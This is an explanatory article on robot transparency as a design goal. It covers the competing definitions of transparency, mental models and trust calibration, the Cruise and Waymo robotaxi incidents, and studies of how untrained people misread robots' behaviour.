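# Robot transparency as a design goal: why autonomous robots are hard to understand for developers and users

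## What does it mean for a robot to be transparent?

An autonomous robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and selects its own movements, without a person steering each one. Transparency is the extent to which people can get accurate, usable information about the robot's goals, senses, decisions and reliability. Engineers want this information to repair robots, and owners want it to live with them. Transparency also matters ethically, because people easily mistake a machine that moves and talks for something it is not. Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2016), in *What Does the Robot Think?*, called transparency a fundamental design requirement for intelligent systems, but researchers disagree about what the word covers.

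### From sensor readings to an action

A robot might carry medicine to an elderly woman in her flat every evening. Its cameras, distance sensors and wheel counters produce streams of numbers, which perception software uses to estimate that the robot is two metres from the kitchen door and that something is lying on the floor. Planning software then picks a goal and a route, and control software converts the route into wheel speeds and corrects them as the robot moves. Then new readings come in and the cycle repeats. Engineers call this classical design sense-plan-act. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls it see-think-act and warns against picturing the stages as sealed boxes in a row, since they run at different speeds and feed information back to one another.

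The estimates can be wrong, or out of date by the time the robot acts on them. *Physical AI* (2026) therefore recommends that each stage pass on its uncertainty along with its best guess. A robot should drive differently when it is two metres from a door, give or take five centimetres, than when that distance could be off by half a metre. If a position estimate comes without its covariance, the standard measure of how widely the true value may vary around the estimate, the planning software is more likely to treat the estimate as exact.

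A robot's internal state is what its software holds at a given moment: the latest sensor readings, the estimates of the world, the active goals and the action it has just selected. Much of this never shows in the robot's movements. If the medicine robot stops in the hallway, an onlooker sees it standing still whether it has met an obstacle, run low on battery or lost track of its position.

*What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) puts the gap between internal state and appearance into a formula. It concerns robots that share control with a person and have to infer what the person wants. At each time step the software holds a predicted goal, *ĝ*, and a belief, *b*, which in robotics means a spread of probability over the possibilities. What the person sees or hears is

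*z* = φ(*m*, *r*; *ĝ*, *b*)

where *m* is the medium (visual or auditory) and *r* is the richness of the message. A sparse message gives only the predicted goal. A rich one also gives information drawn from the belief, so the person can tell a near-certain prediction from a toss-up. The function φ can change while the controller stays exactly as it was. Two robots that behave identically can therefore differ a great deal in transparency.

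The controller is the part of the software that determines what the robot does next. Programmers can write one by hand as a reactive plan, a ranked set of goals and trigger conditions from which the robot repeatedly selects its next action. Wortham and colleagues wrote such a plan for R5, a small tracked robot at the University of Bath. Each of its six top-level goals, called drives, has a priority and a condition that triggers it. Roam runs when no other drive does. Protect Motors takes over when the current in the motors reaches a threshold, for instance on a steep slope; it stops the robot, signals for help and waits. Sleep shuts the robot down temporarily to save the battery. Its priority rises over time, but it can start only near an obstacle, so that people don't trip over a robot parked in the middle of the floor. Once sensor input triggers a drive, the robot works through the smaller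 steps written beneath it. An engineer can identify the element of the plan that made R5 stop, and the planning software can report which elements are running.

The alternative is a trained neural network, a large mathematical function whose settings come from examples instead of a programmer's rules. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) separates networks that receive ready-made estimates, such as joint positions and the location of an object, from "end-to-end" networks that map sensor observations straight to motor controls. An end-to-end network has no separate estimation stage. The weight of a load still affects what the network must do, and a network with memory can infer that weight from a series of observations, but engineers have no labelled variable where they can look it up. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are networks for robots that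 follow spoken or written instructions. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) defines them as systems that require camera images and a natural-language instruction as input and directly generate control commands. *VLAMotor* (2026) gives "move the cup next to the laptop on the desk" as a typical instruction. It explains that some VLAs do the whole job in one network, while others use one component to break the task into basic actions and another to turn those actions into motor commands. Interpreting the numbers inside such a network is a separate research problem.

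### The EPSRC principle

In September 2010 two British research funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and the Arts and Humanities Research Council, held a retreat on robotics for people from technology, industry, the arts, law and the social sciences. The group drew up five rules, which went online in 2011. Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017) reprinted them in a journal as *Principles of robotics*. The rules address the people who design, sell and use robots, because the group saw a robot as a tool that cannot be responsible for anything.

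Under the fourth rule, designers should not make robots deceptive in a way that exploits vulnerable users; "instead their machine nature should be transparent". In a looser version for the general public, "the illusion of emotions and intent" should not be used to exploit such users. The group had robot toys and companions in mind. Once an owner has grown attached to one, the manufacturer could claim that it has needs or desires and charge the owner to meet them. *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (Bryson, 2016) gives the example of someone who hires a house sitter to keep a robot from being lonely.

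In their commentary on the rule, Boden and colleagues accept that a robot may give the impression of real intelligence, and they find this sometimes desirable. Their condition is that the robot's owner, and anyone else who deals with it, can find out its true nature and possibly also the purpose its makers built it for. They compare this to lifting the curtain in *The Wizard of Oz*. They call this rule the most difficult of the five to express clearly, and they do not settle how people should find this out. They ask whether every robot should carry a visible bar code, and whether a parent should be able to look up a toy's functions in a register.

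Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson (2017), in *Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection of autonomous robots*, concede that a manual, even just technical documentation on a website, might satisfy the rule that a robot's "machine nature" should be transparent. They object that users would then have to find, read and understand the document, which some cannot do. A manual also describes what a model of robot does in general, while a user may want to know why their own robot has just stopped in the hallway. The rule does not settle whether "machine nature" includes a robot's present goals and sensor readings or just the fact that it is a machine.

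Some roboticists reject even the modest reading. Bryson reports that some colleagues think their applications require deception, for example to make lonely people feel less lonely. She considers this an empirical question, but doubts they are right because people respond so strongly to fictional characters. Others object that the rule denies robots the chance to be more than ordinary machines. Bryson answers that robots are by definition made by people, and that if a future robot did change what it means to be a machine, telling users about its changed nature would still satisfy the rule.

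### Four meanings of the word

Theodorou and colleagues compared four meanings that "transparency" had by 2017. The differences become clear when a robot delivering medicine stops in a hallway with the evening's tablets still on its tray.

The first sense of transparency, the EPSRC's, is the absence of deception. The woman knows that she owns a manufactured device, so she does not think it is sulking or needs company. The robot is already transparent in this sense, even though she still has no idea why it stopped.

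A second tradition equates transparency with reporting reliability, meaning how prone the system is to error under given conditions. Theodorou and colleagues trace it to experiments that Dzindolet and colleagues published in 2003, in which participants who received extra feedback about an imperfect system's failures could work out when to rely on it. The medicine robot might display a warning that its floor sensor often misreads dark surfaces, and she might then keep an eye on it in the darker rooms. But the warning describes a general tendency, so if the robot stopped one evening, she couldn't use the warning to work out whether the cause was the sensor or a flat battery.

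In a 2006 study, Kim and Hinds had a robot alert people when it behaved unexpectedly. In the flat, this could be a message on the woman's phone after two minutes without progress. This only works if the robot's own software classifies the behaviour as abnormal. If the floor sensor registers a dark rug in the hallway as the top of a staircase, the robot will stop. Stopping at a staircase is correct behaviour, so the software may not send an alert. Theodorou and colleagues compare this approach to replacing one black box with another. They also acknowledge that software can often recognise that something is wrong without being able to diagnose it, for example when sensor readings are very improbable given its model of the surroundings.

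They favour using "transparent" to mean that a robot exposes its ordinary decision-making. The woman, or a visiting technician, can check the robot at any time, including when all is well. Tonight the check would show that the robot still has the goal of delivering the tablets, but that the rule against driving off edges has overridden it because the floor sensor reports a drop. The hallway has a rug but no drop, and a robot that was transparent only in one of the other three senses would not have led her to the rug.

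They base this choice on the EPSRC rule. They reason that reports of unreliability and odd behaviour deal with exceptional circumstances, whereas a duty not to deceive always holds, so transparency is better understood as a general characteristic of the machine. The inference is loose, because a manufacturer can be honest about what a product is without continuously explaining how it reaches each decision. The hallway example supports their definition better than the rule does, because the woman there needs to know the current decision and its cause. They make a similar practical argument that developers could debug a transparent robot as they debug ordinary software.

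They define transparency as an "always-available mechanism able to report a system's behaviour, reliability, senses, and goals". In practice, a user should be able to request accurate information about

- the robot's capabilities;
- its goals, and its progress towards them;
- its sensory inputs;
- its reliability;
- any unexpected events.

The answers must also come in a form that people can understand, which means leaving out detail. A robot running a reactive plan may use elements of that plan thousands of times a minute, far too fast for anyone to follow. There is a separate dispute about how much of this detail each kind of user should receive.

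### Explainability, interpretability and verification

Writers differ on how to distinguish transparency from related concepts. In *IEEE P7001*, Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) cite a survey in which 73 of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines included transparency, more than any other principle. They complain that the guidelines issued since the EPSRC rules each define it vaguely and in their own way. They were drafting a technical standard on transparency for the engineering association IEEE, which has since ratified it, according to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023). The draft defines transparency as an honest transfer of information about the causes of a system's behaviour, in a form meaningful to the recipient. The information may come from the system "or its designers", so a good manual can provide some transparency, and the standard makes it the lowest level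 for users.

The same draft defines explainability as the extent to which non-experts can access a system's internal state and decision-making. Four years earlier, Wortham and Theodorou (2017) had defined transparency in almost the same words in *Robot Transparency, Trust and Utility*. The American standards institute NIST (2023) uses transparency for what happened in a system, explainability for how it made a decision, and interpretability for why. In *Joint Action Language Modelling for Transparent Policy Execution*, Wulff, Maharjan and colleagues (2025) use transparency for both what and how, and explainability for why, which transparency leaves people to infer. *Should robots display what they hear?* also assigns "what" to transparency and "why" to explainability. A reader who doesn't check each source's definitions will mistake these differences in wording for contradictions.

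It helps to use transparency as the broad term and define explainability and interpretability more narrowly. Explainability is a system's capacity to give reasons for a particular action, usually on request. For example, when someone asks a robot why it stopped, it replies that its sensor shows a drop. A screen that continuously displays the sensor reading also makes the robot more transparent, but doesn't explain its actions. Interpretability is the study of which computations inside a trained neural network produce its behaviour, and specialists do most of this work. *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (2025) distinguishes explainability from interpretability in much the same way, and adds legibility, a robot's ability to move so that onlookers can tell what it is about to do.

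Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring transparency in intelligent robots*, found that people outside the field group these ideas differently. The team built a questionnaire from four expected dimensions of transparency: explainability, legibility, predictability, and meta-understanding, the sense of having grasped how the robot works overall. Across three stages with 1,223 participants, the answers fell into three groups. Explainability and predictability remained separate, while legibility and meta-understanding largely merged into a factor the team named illegibility, because it consists mostly of complaints, such as finding the robot's functioning a mystery. The questionnaire measures *perceived* transparency. A robot that gives fluent but false explanations could score well, so a high score doesn't show that its information is accurate.

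Verification differs from transparency. It means checking that a robot meets its specification. Winfield and colleagues summarise it as the question "is this system right?", and validation as "is this the right system?". Engineers might verify that the medicine robot never exceeds walking pace near a person, and its owner could still find it baffling. A robot with an excellent display could also show her accurately that it is about to fetch the wrong box. Wortham and colleagues therefore treat the need for a useful picture of the robot as independent of whether anyone has verified its behaviour. Certification involves both transparency and verification, because under the IEEE draft manufacturers should show safety certifiers how they verified the system.

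### Mental models and trust calibration

A mental model is a person's own idea of how the robot works, which they use to explain and predict what it does. Wortham and colleagues hold that people inevitably form such models when they deal with complex machines, and that a wrong or inadequate model exposes them to self-deception or harm. They also write that a model of another agent's mind need not be accurate so long as it predicts behaviour, which fits a little awkwardly with the demand for accurate information. For example, a woman whose robot keeps stopping at a rug in the hallway may decide that it dislikes the hallway. This predicts the stops until someone moves the rug to the bedroom. Designers can't directly control what she concludes, but as Wortham and Theodorou point out, they can adjust the information that the robot makes available to her.

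A person's mental model of a robot matters because it guides how far they rely on it. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. This attitude influences reliance, which is a behaviour, but does not fully determine it. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the machine can do. When people overtrust automation, they rely on it even though it is failing. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, for example, did not intervene after the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Distrust leads people to reject automation that works, as some paper-mill operators did with automated controllers.

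For robots, trust calibration means relying on the machine only as far as its capabilities warrant. Lee and See add that trust can be more or less specific to a function. The medicine robot may be good at carrying a tray but poor at telling two similar boxes apart. An owner with well-calibrated trust would let it carry the tray and read the label herself. If she trusted it equally for both tasks, she would rely on it too much for one or too little for the other.

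On this account, more transparency should sometimes mean less trust. A display that reveals a bad floor sensor is working as intended if the owner then relies on the robot less near dark rugs. Wortham and Theodorou suggest that people may need trust only where a robot is not fully transparent, and so need less of it as transparency increases. Similarly, Lee and See argue that trust guides people's use of automation in general when a system is too complex for them to understand completely. Few owners will inspect more than a small part of what their robot's software does, and they will go on trusting the rest, whether or not that trust is justified.

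## Why would more robots in daily life call for transparency tools?

Some researchers argue that robots need to be more transparent because there are going to be more of them. Rotsidis, Theodorou and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, open with this argument before they describe a phone app that displays a robot's current goals. They state it in two sentences. Filled out with what members of the same group had written earlier, it has four premises and a conclusion:

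1. Robots are becoming an integral part of society.
2. Developers can find robots difficult to understand, and users find them harder still.
3. People with a wrong mental model of a robot may rely on it too much, refuse to use it, or get hurt.
4. Tools that expose a robot's internal state give people a better mental model.
5. Therefore society increasingly needs such tools, and they should be affordable and easy to use.

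The four premises are empirical. Researchers have studied users' misreadings and developers' difficulties separately, and either body of evidence could turn out weaker than the argument requires. The conclusion adds a value judgement that avoiding these mistakes is worth the money, the engineering time and the users' attention, so a critic could accept all four premises and still prefer a cheaper remedy. Wortham and colleagues also argue that designers are responsible for making unfamiliar kinds of machine understandable, because people's ability to understand others evolved among humans and animals.

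The word "increasingly" is justified only if harmful misunderstandings become more frequent as robots spread. If people have *N* encounters with robots in a year and a share *p* of them end in a harmful misunderstanding, the expected number of harmful misunderstandings is *Np*. More robots mean a larger *N*, but *p* may fall as people get used to them. If *p* falls by the same factor that *N* rises, the total does not change.

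### How many robots do people meet?

The premise that robots are becoming more common in daily life is easiest to check for robotaxis, or driverless taxis. In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, announced an inquiry into cars run by Waymo, a company owned by Alphabet. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) puts the number of cars at 2,895. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026) adds that this is nearly three quarters of the vehicles Waymo owns, which implies a fleet of about 3,900. In 2023 a competitor, Cruise, recalled the driving software of its robotaxis. Its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covered 950 systems. Because the two figures come from different companies, they give a sense of scale but not a growth rate.

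A fleet of four thousand cars is small, but most of the people who have to deal with a robotaxi didn't order it. They are crossing the road, driving a school bus or putting out a fire. Robots are therefore becoming part of daily life on the streets of some American cities. Robotaxi counts don't show whether the same is true in private homes, or in care homes and hospitals, where Wortham and colleagues consider transparency particularly important because the people there may be vulnerable.

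Robotaxis are also useful for testing the rest of the argument because their accidents leave detailed records. Researchers can use these records to examine who lacked which information and whether having it would have changed anything.

### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. It stopped, then drove on with her underneath. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how the company had dealt with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the technical causes. Cruise filed both reports with California's utilities commission (Cruise, 2024).

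The empty robotaxi was waiting at a red light next to a Nissan with a human driver. When the light changed, both cars moved off, and a woman started across the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The table combines Exponent's findings with the timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), an analysis by a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University.

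| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | On the street | In the robotaxi's software |
|---|---|---|
| −4.8 | The woman is in front of the approaching Nissan | The predicted paths of woman and Nissan are consistent with a collision, but the software does not consider one |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | No prediction that she or the Nissan will enter the robotaxi's lane |
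| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane | Tracking of her is intermittent |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi is travelling at 19.1 mph | It detects "occupied space" ahead and commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph | It registers a collision from the side |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops with her underneath | It has selected a pullover to the edge of the road |
| 1.83 | It moves off, dragging her | It is carrying out the pullover |
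| 5.8 | Her legs are making a wheel slip | It detects a mismatch between the wheels and begins to stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest about 20 feet (6 metres) further on | It still has not classified her as a person under the car |

The software's wrong inference about which side of the car had been hit was the main cause of the harm after the first stop. The software located a collision by checking its record of the objects it had been tracking just before. The woman was lying so close to the bumper that the lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, could detect only her raised leg, so the software placed her beside the car. After a frontal impact it would have made an emergency stop and stayed put, but after a side impact it was designed to pull over first. The car was already in the outermost lane, where a pullover is supposed to end, but its digital map mislabelled the edge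 of that lane, so the software looked for somewhere else to stop.

A camera on the left side had the woman's lower legs in view the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and did not track them. Exponent found no broken sensor or software fault that could have contributed, yet the system as a whole reached the wrong conclusion.

It is less clear whether the robotaxi could have avoided hitting her in the first place. Exponent concludes in its summary that it might not have been able to, even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. But Koopman points to a calculation elsewhere in Exponent's analysis in which braking at the moment she entered the lane would have prevented contact. There is no such disagreement about the robotaxi's second movement, since Exponent accepts that an attentive human driver would have noticed some kind of impact and would not have driven on without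 checking.

### Who knew what, and when

Cruise's remote assistance staff, contractors in Arizona, connected to the car within five seconds, while it was still moving. According to notes from a later internal interview, one of them saw the woman land on the bonnet and heard "the bumps", and another saw the car pulling over. Koopman concludes that they seem to have known about the dragging almost at once. Quinn Emanuel could not interview them and is more cautious about what they understood.

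A bystander's call alerted the emergency services two minutes after the crash, and Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors ever called them. Firefighters found the woman pinned under Cruise's driverless car, and their department's public statement did not mention the Nissan that had also hit her. Cruise's managers had a 14-second clip that showed the Nissan hitting her but ended before the driverless car dragged her. They spent the night trying to correct news reports that blamed their car.

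Cruise already had the missing facts. A 45-second video that included the dragging became available at 2:14 a.m., but the system did not notify anyone until 6:28. By 2:23, a company database held a contractor's photographs of a trail of blood at the scene. At 3:45 an engineer worked out from the remote assistance data that the car had probably moved one or two car lengths with the woman beneath it, and posted this to colleagues. By the end of a 6 a.m. meeting with more than 100 people, some senior leaders also knew. The communications team kept telling reporters into the afternoon that the car had come to "a complete stop immediately" after the impact.

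Later that morning, Cruise met NHTSA and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licensed its driverless cars. Cruise's staff had agreed to play the full video and let it "speak for itself". An engineer played it over a failing home internet connection, and none of his colleagues mentioned the dragging. NHTSA received the file that afternoon. City police, fire and transport officials saw the video without interruption the same day and discussed the dragging with Cruise. The DMV said its own viewing ended at the first stop and that it learned of the second movement from another agency. Cruise's one-day and ten-day written reports to NHTSA omitted the dragging. The public first read about it in *Forbes* on 6 October, and the DMV suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October.

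Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise had intended to mislead regulators and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude. This finding calls for caution because Cruise and General Motors were the firm's clients, and the firm did not interview the regulators. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2024) notes that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that its published analysis is heavily redacted. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favorably as possible.

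### What a display could have changed

If the robotaxi had broadcast its internal state to everyone concerned, its message at the moment of impact would have been "side collision, pulling over". This would have accurately reported the software's state but misdescribed what had happened on the street. The car then stood still for about a twentieth of a second before moving off, which was too short for anyone to read the message and intervene. The woman had no wrong belief about the robotaxi that a better display could have corrected, so her injury is poor evidence for the premise that wrong mental models lead to harm.

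The aftermath of the accident also supports the case for transparency. Rescuers repeatedly asked the remote staff to disable the car and make sure it was not going to move. A simple indicator on the vehicle would have shown the people working beside its wheels whether it could still move. Engineers did have something like a transparency tool. Webviz, Cruise's own tool for viewing recorded sensor and software data, helped Exponent reconstruct how the software reached its decisions and explain the accident.

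The regulators, by contrast, were uninformed because Cruise's staff had the information but did not share it. Showing the company more of the robot's internal state would not have changed that, although a record sent directly to the DMV might have.

### A robotaxi that asked for help

In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was loading children. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reported that the car then sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered no, and the car drove past while the bus still had its stop arms out. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody crashed.

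This car did well under definitions of transparency that require a robot to report its uncertainty. It identified the fact it needed and asked a human agent about it in ordinary English before acting. The agent gave the wrong answer, for reasons not yet established. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. The question may have included too little information. A yes-or-no prompt doesn't tell the agent what the cameras have detected or how confident the software is. A message such as "stop arm probably extended" might have made the agent look again, though it might have made no difference to an agent with a poor view or too little time.

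In a second, contrasting Waymo case from the same month, a child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV in Santa Monica, California, and a Waymo car hit the child, according to NHTSA. The NTSB reports that the car was travelling at 17 mph before it braked and that the injuries were minor. The car stopped almost immediately, and a remote agent called the emergency number and only later directed the car to the kerb. Nothing in these preliminary accounts suggests that anyone misunderstood the robot. The response after the impact was close to what Koopman had recommended after the Cruise collision, and it depended on a rule about when to move and a person available to apply it.

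### Would something else work better?

Cruise's remedy was a software update that, according to its recall filing, would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. This would help a pedestrian under a car more than any display would, so critics of transparency can fairly ask why engineers shouldn't focus on verifying and certifying behaviour instead.

Rare failures are hard to find in advance. Cruise estimated that its flaw could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles before the accident. If such events occur at random, the chance of driving a distance *d* without one is *e*^(−*d*/*m*), where *m* is the average distance between them. For five million miles, that chance is 61% to 95%, so Cruise would most likely have seen nothing wrong however carefully it watched its cars on the road.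 Simulation can cover more cases, but only those that someone thinks to simulate, and Cruise staff described this one as an "insane hypothetical".

Fixes can also fail. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes of school buses, as The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports. Waymo said that all its cars had the corrected version by 17 November. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the incidents reported to the regulator happened after that date. St-Pierre reports Waymo's response that it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026. People outside the company discovered that the fix was incomplete by watching the cars' behaviour, without access to their internal state, so the case supports outside scrutiny more strongly than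 it supports displays.

Simpler behaviour is a stronger alternative to transparency tools. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that Cruise could have avoided the dragging by having the car wait for remote confirmation after hitting a pedestrian, or by keeping a safety driver on board. A car that always stays put after a collision is also easier to understand, because rescuers can learn the rule once and don't need a screen to show which of several manoeuvres it has chosen. However, this rule would leave more stationary cars in the road, and Koopman suspects that public anger over stranded robotaxis had pushed Cruise towards moving them quickly. The designer of a home robot with dozens of tasks can simplify some of its behaviour, such as what it does after a bump, but making all of its behaviour obvious would mean removing much of what the robot can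 do.

Training helps staff, but nobody can train every pedestrian. Cruise had a written plan for serious incidents, but one interviewee said staff had abandoned it as "too manually intensive". Koopman recommends regular practice. Remote agents can also practise reading school-bus signals.

Liability gives companies a reason to build safer machines, and it has the advantage of not requiring the public to understand them. But someone still has to establish what the machine did. In its suspension order, the DMV complained that Cruise's omission hindered it from judging the safety of the cars in good time. Penalties therefore depend on records and on duties to hand them over, so the argument for liability is also an argument for one kind of transparency.

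Experience is a less reliable guide to robots than to lifts. People can ride in lifts without knowing how they work because a lift does very few things and does them the same way each time. Lifts also display their floor and direction, which is about as much internal state as a passenger can use. A robot may stop in a hallway for many unrelated reasons, and a software update can change its behaviour overnight. This varies by robot, and an owner may soon know a robot vacuum cleaner as well as a lift.

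### Do people need to know the hidden state at all?

Jung (2026), in *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics*, questions an assumption behind the case for transparency tools. Much of robotics, he writes, takes for granted that hidden internal states cause behaviour and that understanding someone means inferring those states. On this view, a robot becomes understandable by revealing what is going on inside it. Jung draws on ethnomethodology, the study of the everyday methods people use to make their actions intelligible to each other, to argue that most social understanding doesn't work that way. On his account, a raised hand becomes a greeting when the other person waves back, not because of an intention behind it.

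Jung infers that designers should look for explainability in the interaction between person and robot. A robot should use each of its actions partly to test how people respond, and repair the misunderstanding if they respond unexpectedly. If the medicine robot from the earlier example stops in front of its owner, it might edge forward, see whether she steps aside, and back off if she doesn't. The two could settle who goes first without the robot reporting its goals or sensor readings.

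This account works well for passing someone in a hallway. It fits less well when a robot has stopped because it mistakes a rug for a drop, since mutual adjustment will not correct the sensor reading. Interaction also takes time and room for harmless mistakes. The woman in San Francisco had neither, and a regulator cannot interact with an event that is already over. Jung accepts that reasoning about internal states has its uses, but objects to treating it as the foundation for all social behaviour in robots.

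*Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* combines the two positions. It pairs transparency with "human awareness", a robot's ability to interpret what people are doing. A robot without human awareness would explain itself poorly, for instance by giving a busy person more information than they can take in. If a socially skilled robot lacked transparency, people could come to trust it blindly. This is a position paper and reports no experiment, but it shows that a designer can take interaction seriously without giving up on transparency.

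Rotsidis and colleagues write that transparency should provide enough information "to ensure at least human accountability", rather than "complete comprehension", which would "severely limit the scope of human achievement". This limited goal answers the objection about lifts, since passengers need not understand the motor as long as someone can find out why it failed and who was responsible.

The concession also weakens the link between the premises and the conclusion. The premises about users' mental models support a cheap app that an owner can point at a robot, but accountability requires reliable records, investigators who can read them and companies that have to hand them over. The owner of a medicine robot might benefit from both. After the San Francisco collision, the DMV needed the records, because an app that displayed the car's current goals would not have shown what the car had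 done the night before.

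## Why do people without training misread robots?

People who argue for transparency tools assume that ordinary users find robots hard to understand. Wortham and Theodorou give the example of nurses who worked alongside robots at an American community hospital. The nurses kept trying to explain the robots' behaviour, and asked themselves and each other, "Is the robot supposed to do this or did I do something wrong?" They questioned even normal behaviour and sometimes mistook it for an error.

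Wortham and Theodorou report the study second-hand. They date it to 2006 and cite *Who Should I Blame?* (Kim and Hinds, 2006), a paper on how a robot's autonomy and transparency affect people's judgements of responsibility. The observations probably come from slightly earlier fieldwork. In the talk *Who Am I If a Robot Can Do My Job?*, Hinds (2005) described an ethnography, a study of people in their normal surroundings, carried out with Rosanne Siino when an autonomous mobile robot arrived at a community hospital. Such fieldwork can show that nurses mistook normal behaviour for error, but Wortham and Theodorou don't say how often this happened.

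*Signal or 'Noise'* (Stiber, Khan and colleagues, 2026) recorded the same mistake on video. The researchers left a coffee-making robot arm in a university hallway for about three weeks, and 49 people used it. The robot made 43 real errors, some of which the researchers had programmed. Some visitors also counted three other behaviours as errors: gripping cups tightly, taking two cups at a time and pulling hard on the capsule dispenser. The tight grip made the robot less likely to miss a cup, and the second cup kept the drink from being too hot to hold.

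Visitors stepped in to help after 44% of the errors, but the robot could not recognise help. When visitors did the wrong thing without noticing, they blamed the robot. They had good reason to be suspicious, because something did go wrong in 25 of the 39 recorded interactions.

### One movement, many causes

Proof News' *Can Robots Help Busy Nurses?* describes Moxi, a 300-pound robot that carried medication and blood samples at a hospital near Seattle. When something blocked its charging spot, Moxi spun in circles. A nurse who saw only the spinning could have blamed a broken wheel or a software crash, and so not thought to clear the charging spot.

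Probability theory shows why watching more closely may not help. If someone sees a medicine robot stop in a hallway, Bayes' rule gives the probability of a particular cause *c*:

P(*c* | stop) = P(stop | *c*) × P(*c*) / P(stop)

Suppose an obstacle, a low battery and a lost position would each make the robot stop every time. Then P(stop | *c*) equals 1 for each cause *c*, so seeing the robot stop doesn't change their relative probabilities. The observer's conclusion depends on P(*c*), how likely each cause seemed beforehand. An engineer who knows that the floor sensor misreads dark rugs starts with a useful estimate. An untrained owner has to base one on other sources, such as experience with people and animals, the robot's appearance, or films.

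People also see themselves as a possible cause of a robot's behavior. *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants gave a robot commands to change how it moved. When a command was unclear, one version of the system asked a clarifying question, while a simpler version left the motion unchanged. Participants still tended to believe that their command had worked when the requested change was hard to perceive. The paper connects this to the illusion of control, the tendency to credit one's own action for what happens next. The nurses' question "did I do something wrong?" has the same source, since a person who has just touched or spoken to a robot can't easily tell whether that made any difference.

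### Borrowing from human minds

Wortham and Theodorou suggest that non-specialists interpret a robot using a default theory of "other agents", which assumes that the robot has human-like motives. They offer an evolutionary explanation. For a prey animal, mistaking rustling leaves for a predator does little harm, while the reverse mistake may be fatal. Evolution would therefore favour a bias towards seeing agents, especially hostile ones. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, and they call for more research. The explanation also fits poorly with the fact that many owners grow fond of their robots.

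Kopecka and Such (2025), in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, looked for such assumptions without asking about them directly. They showed 180 people in the UK a picture of one of three robots, introduced as an autonomous household helper. Each participant described the robot in three words, then read descriptions of ten actions it had taken, drawn from a list of 26. For each action, they wrote the explanation they would expect the robot to give.

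Kopecka and Such sorted the 1,800 explanations, counting one as mind-like if it implied that the robot could think, want, perceive, feel or choose. They did not count references to programming, a user's instruction, a regular schedule or a sensor. The human-likeness scores in the table come from an existing database of robot pictures.

| Robot | Human-likeness (out of 100) | Mind-like explanations | Human traits among 180 descriptions | Robotic traits among 180 descriptions |
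|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota's Human Support Robot | 9.85 | 64% | 17 | 39 |
| Nao | 45.92 | 72% | 38 | 24 |
| Nadine | 96.95 | 74% | 44 | 17 |

Even for the Toyota robot, which has a gripper arm and hardly resembles a person, people gave mind-like explanations almost two-thirds of the time. But the study defined "mind-like" broadly. It counted "The fridge was empty" because the robot would have had to perceive the fridge, and "To keep the plant healthy" because it states a desire. An engineer could say either about a machine without believing that it has a mind. The result is better evidence that people explain a robot's behavior by what it has detected and what it is for than that they think robots have minds.

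The participants also seem to have drawn mostly on the parts of human psychology that are useful for explaining housework. Only four explanations mentioned a feeling, and only two mentioned a choice between alternatives.

What people say about a robot's mind also depends on when someone asks them. *Perspectives on agency* (Takayama, 2011) distinguishes a person's sense of a robot in the moment from their view on reflection. A robot vacuum cleaner may seem like an agent to its owner while the dog is barking at it, and the owner may later deny that it is one. Kopecka and Such cite an earlier study in which people who were asked directly ascribed minds only to robots above a certain level of human-likeness. They suspect that people spontaneously ascribe minds to a wider range of robots than they do on reflection. If so, an owner can know that a robot has no feelings and still misjudge what it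 will do next.

### How appearance changes expectations

The share of mind-like explanations rose with the robots' human-likeness, but the correlation was weak (ρ = 0.176, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Most of the rise came between the Toyota robot and Nao. None of the three common kinds of mind-like explanation (thinking, wanting and perceiving) rose significantly on its own. Kopecka and Such ran many statistical tests without correcting for how many they ran, which they justify by calling the study exploratory. They also used only one robot for each level of human-likeness, so some other difference between the three robots could explain the result.

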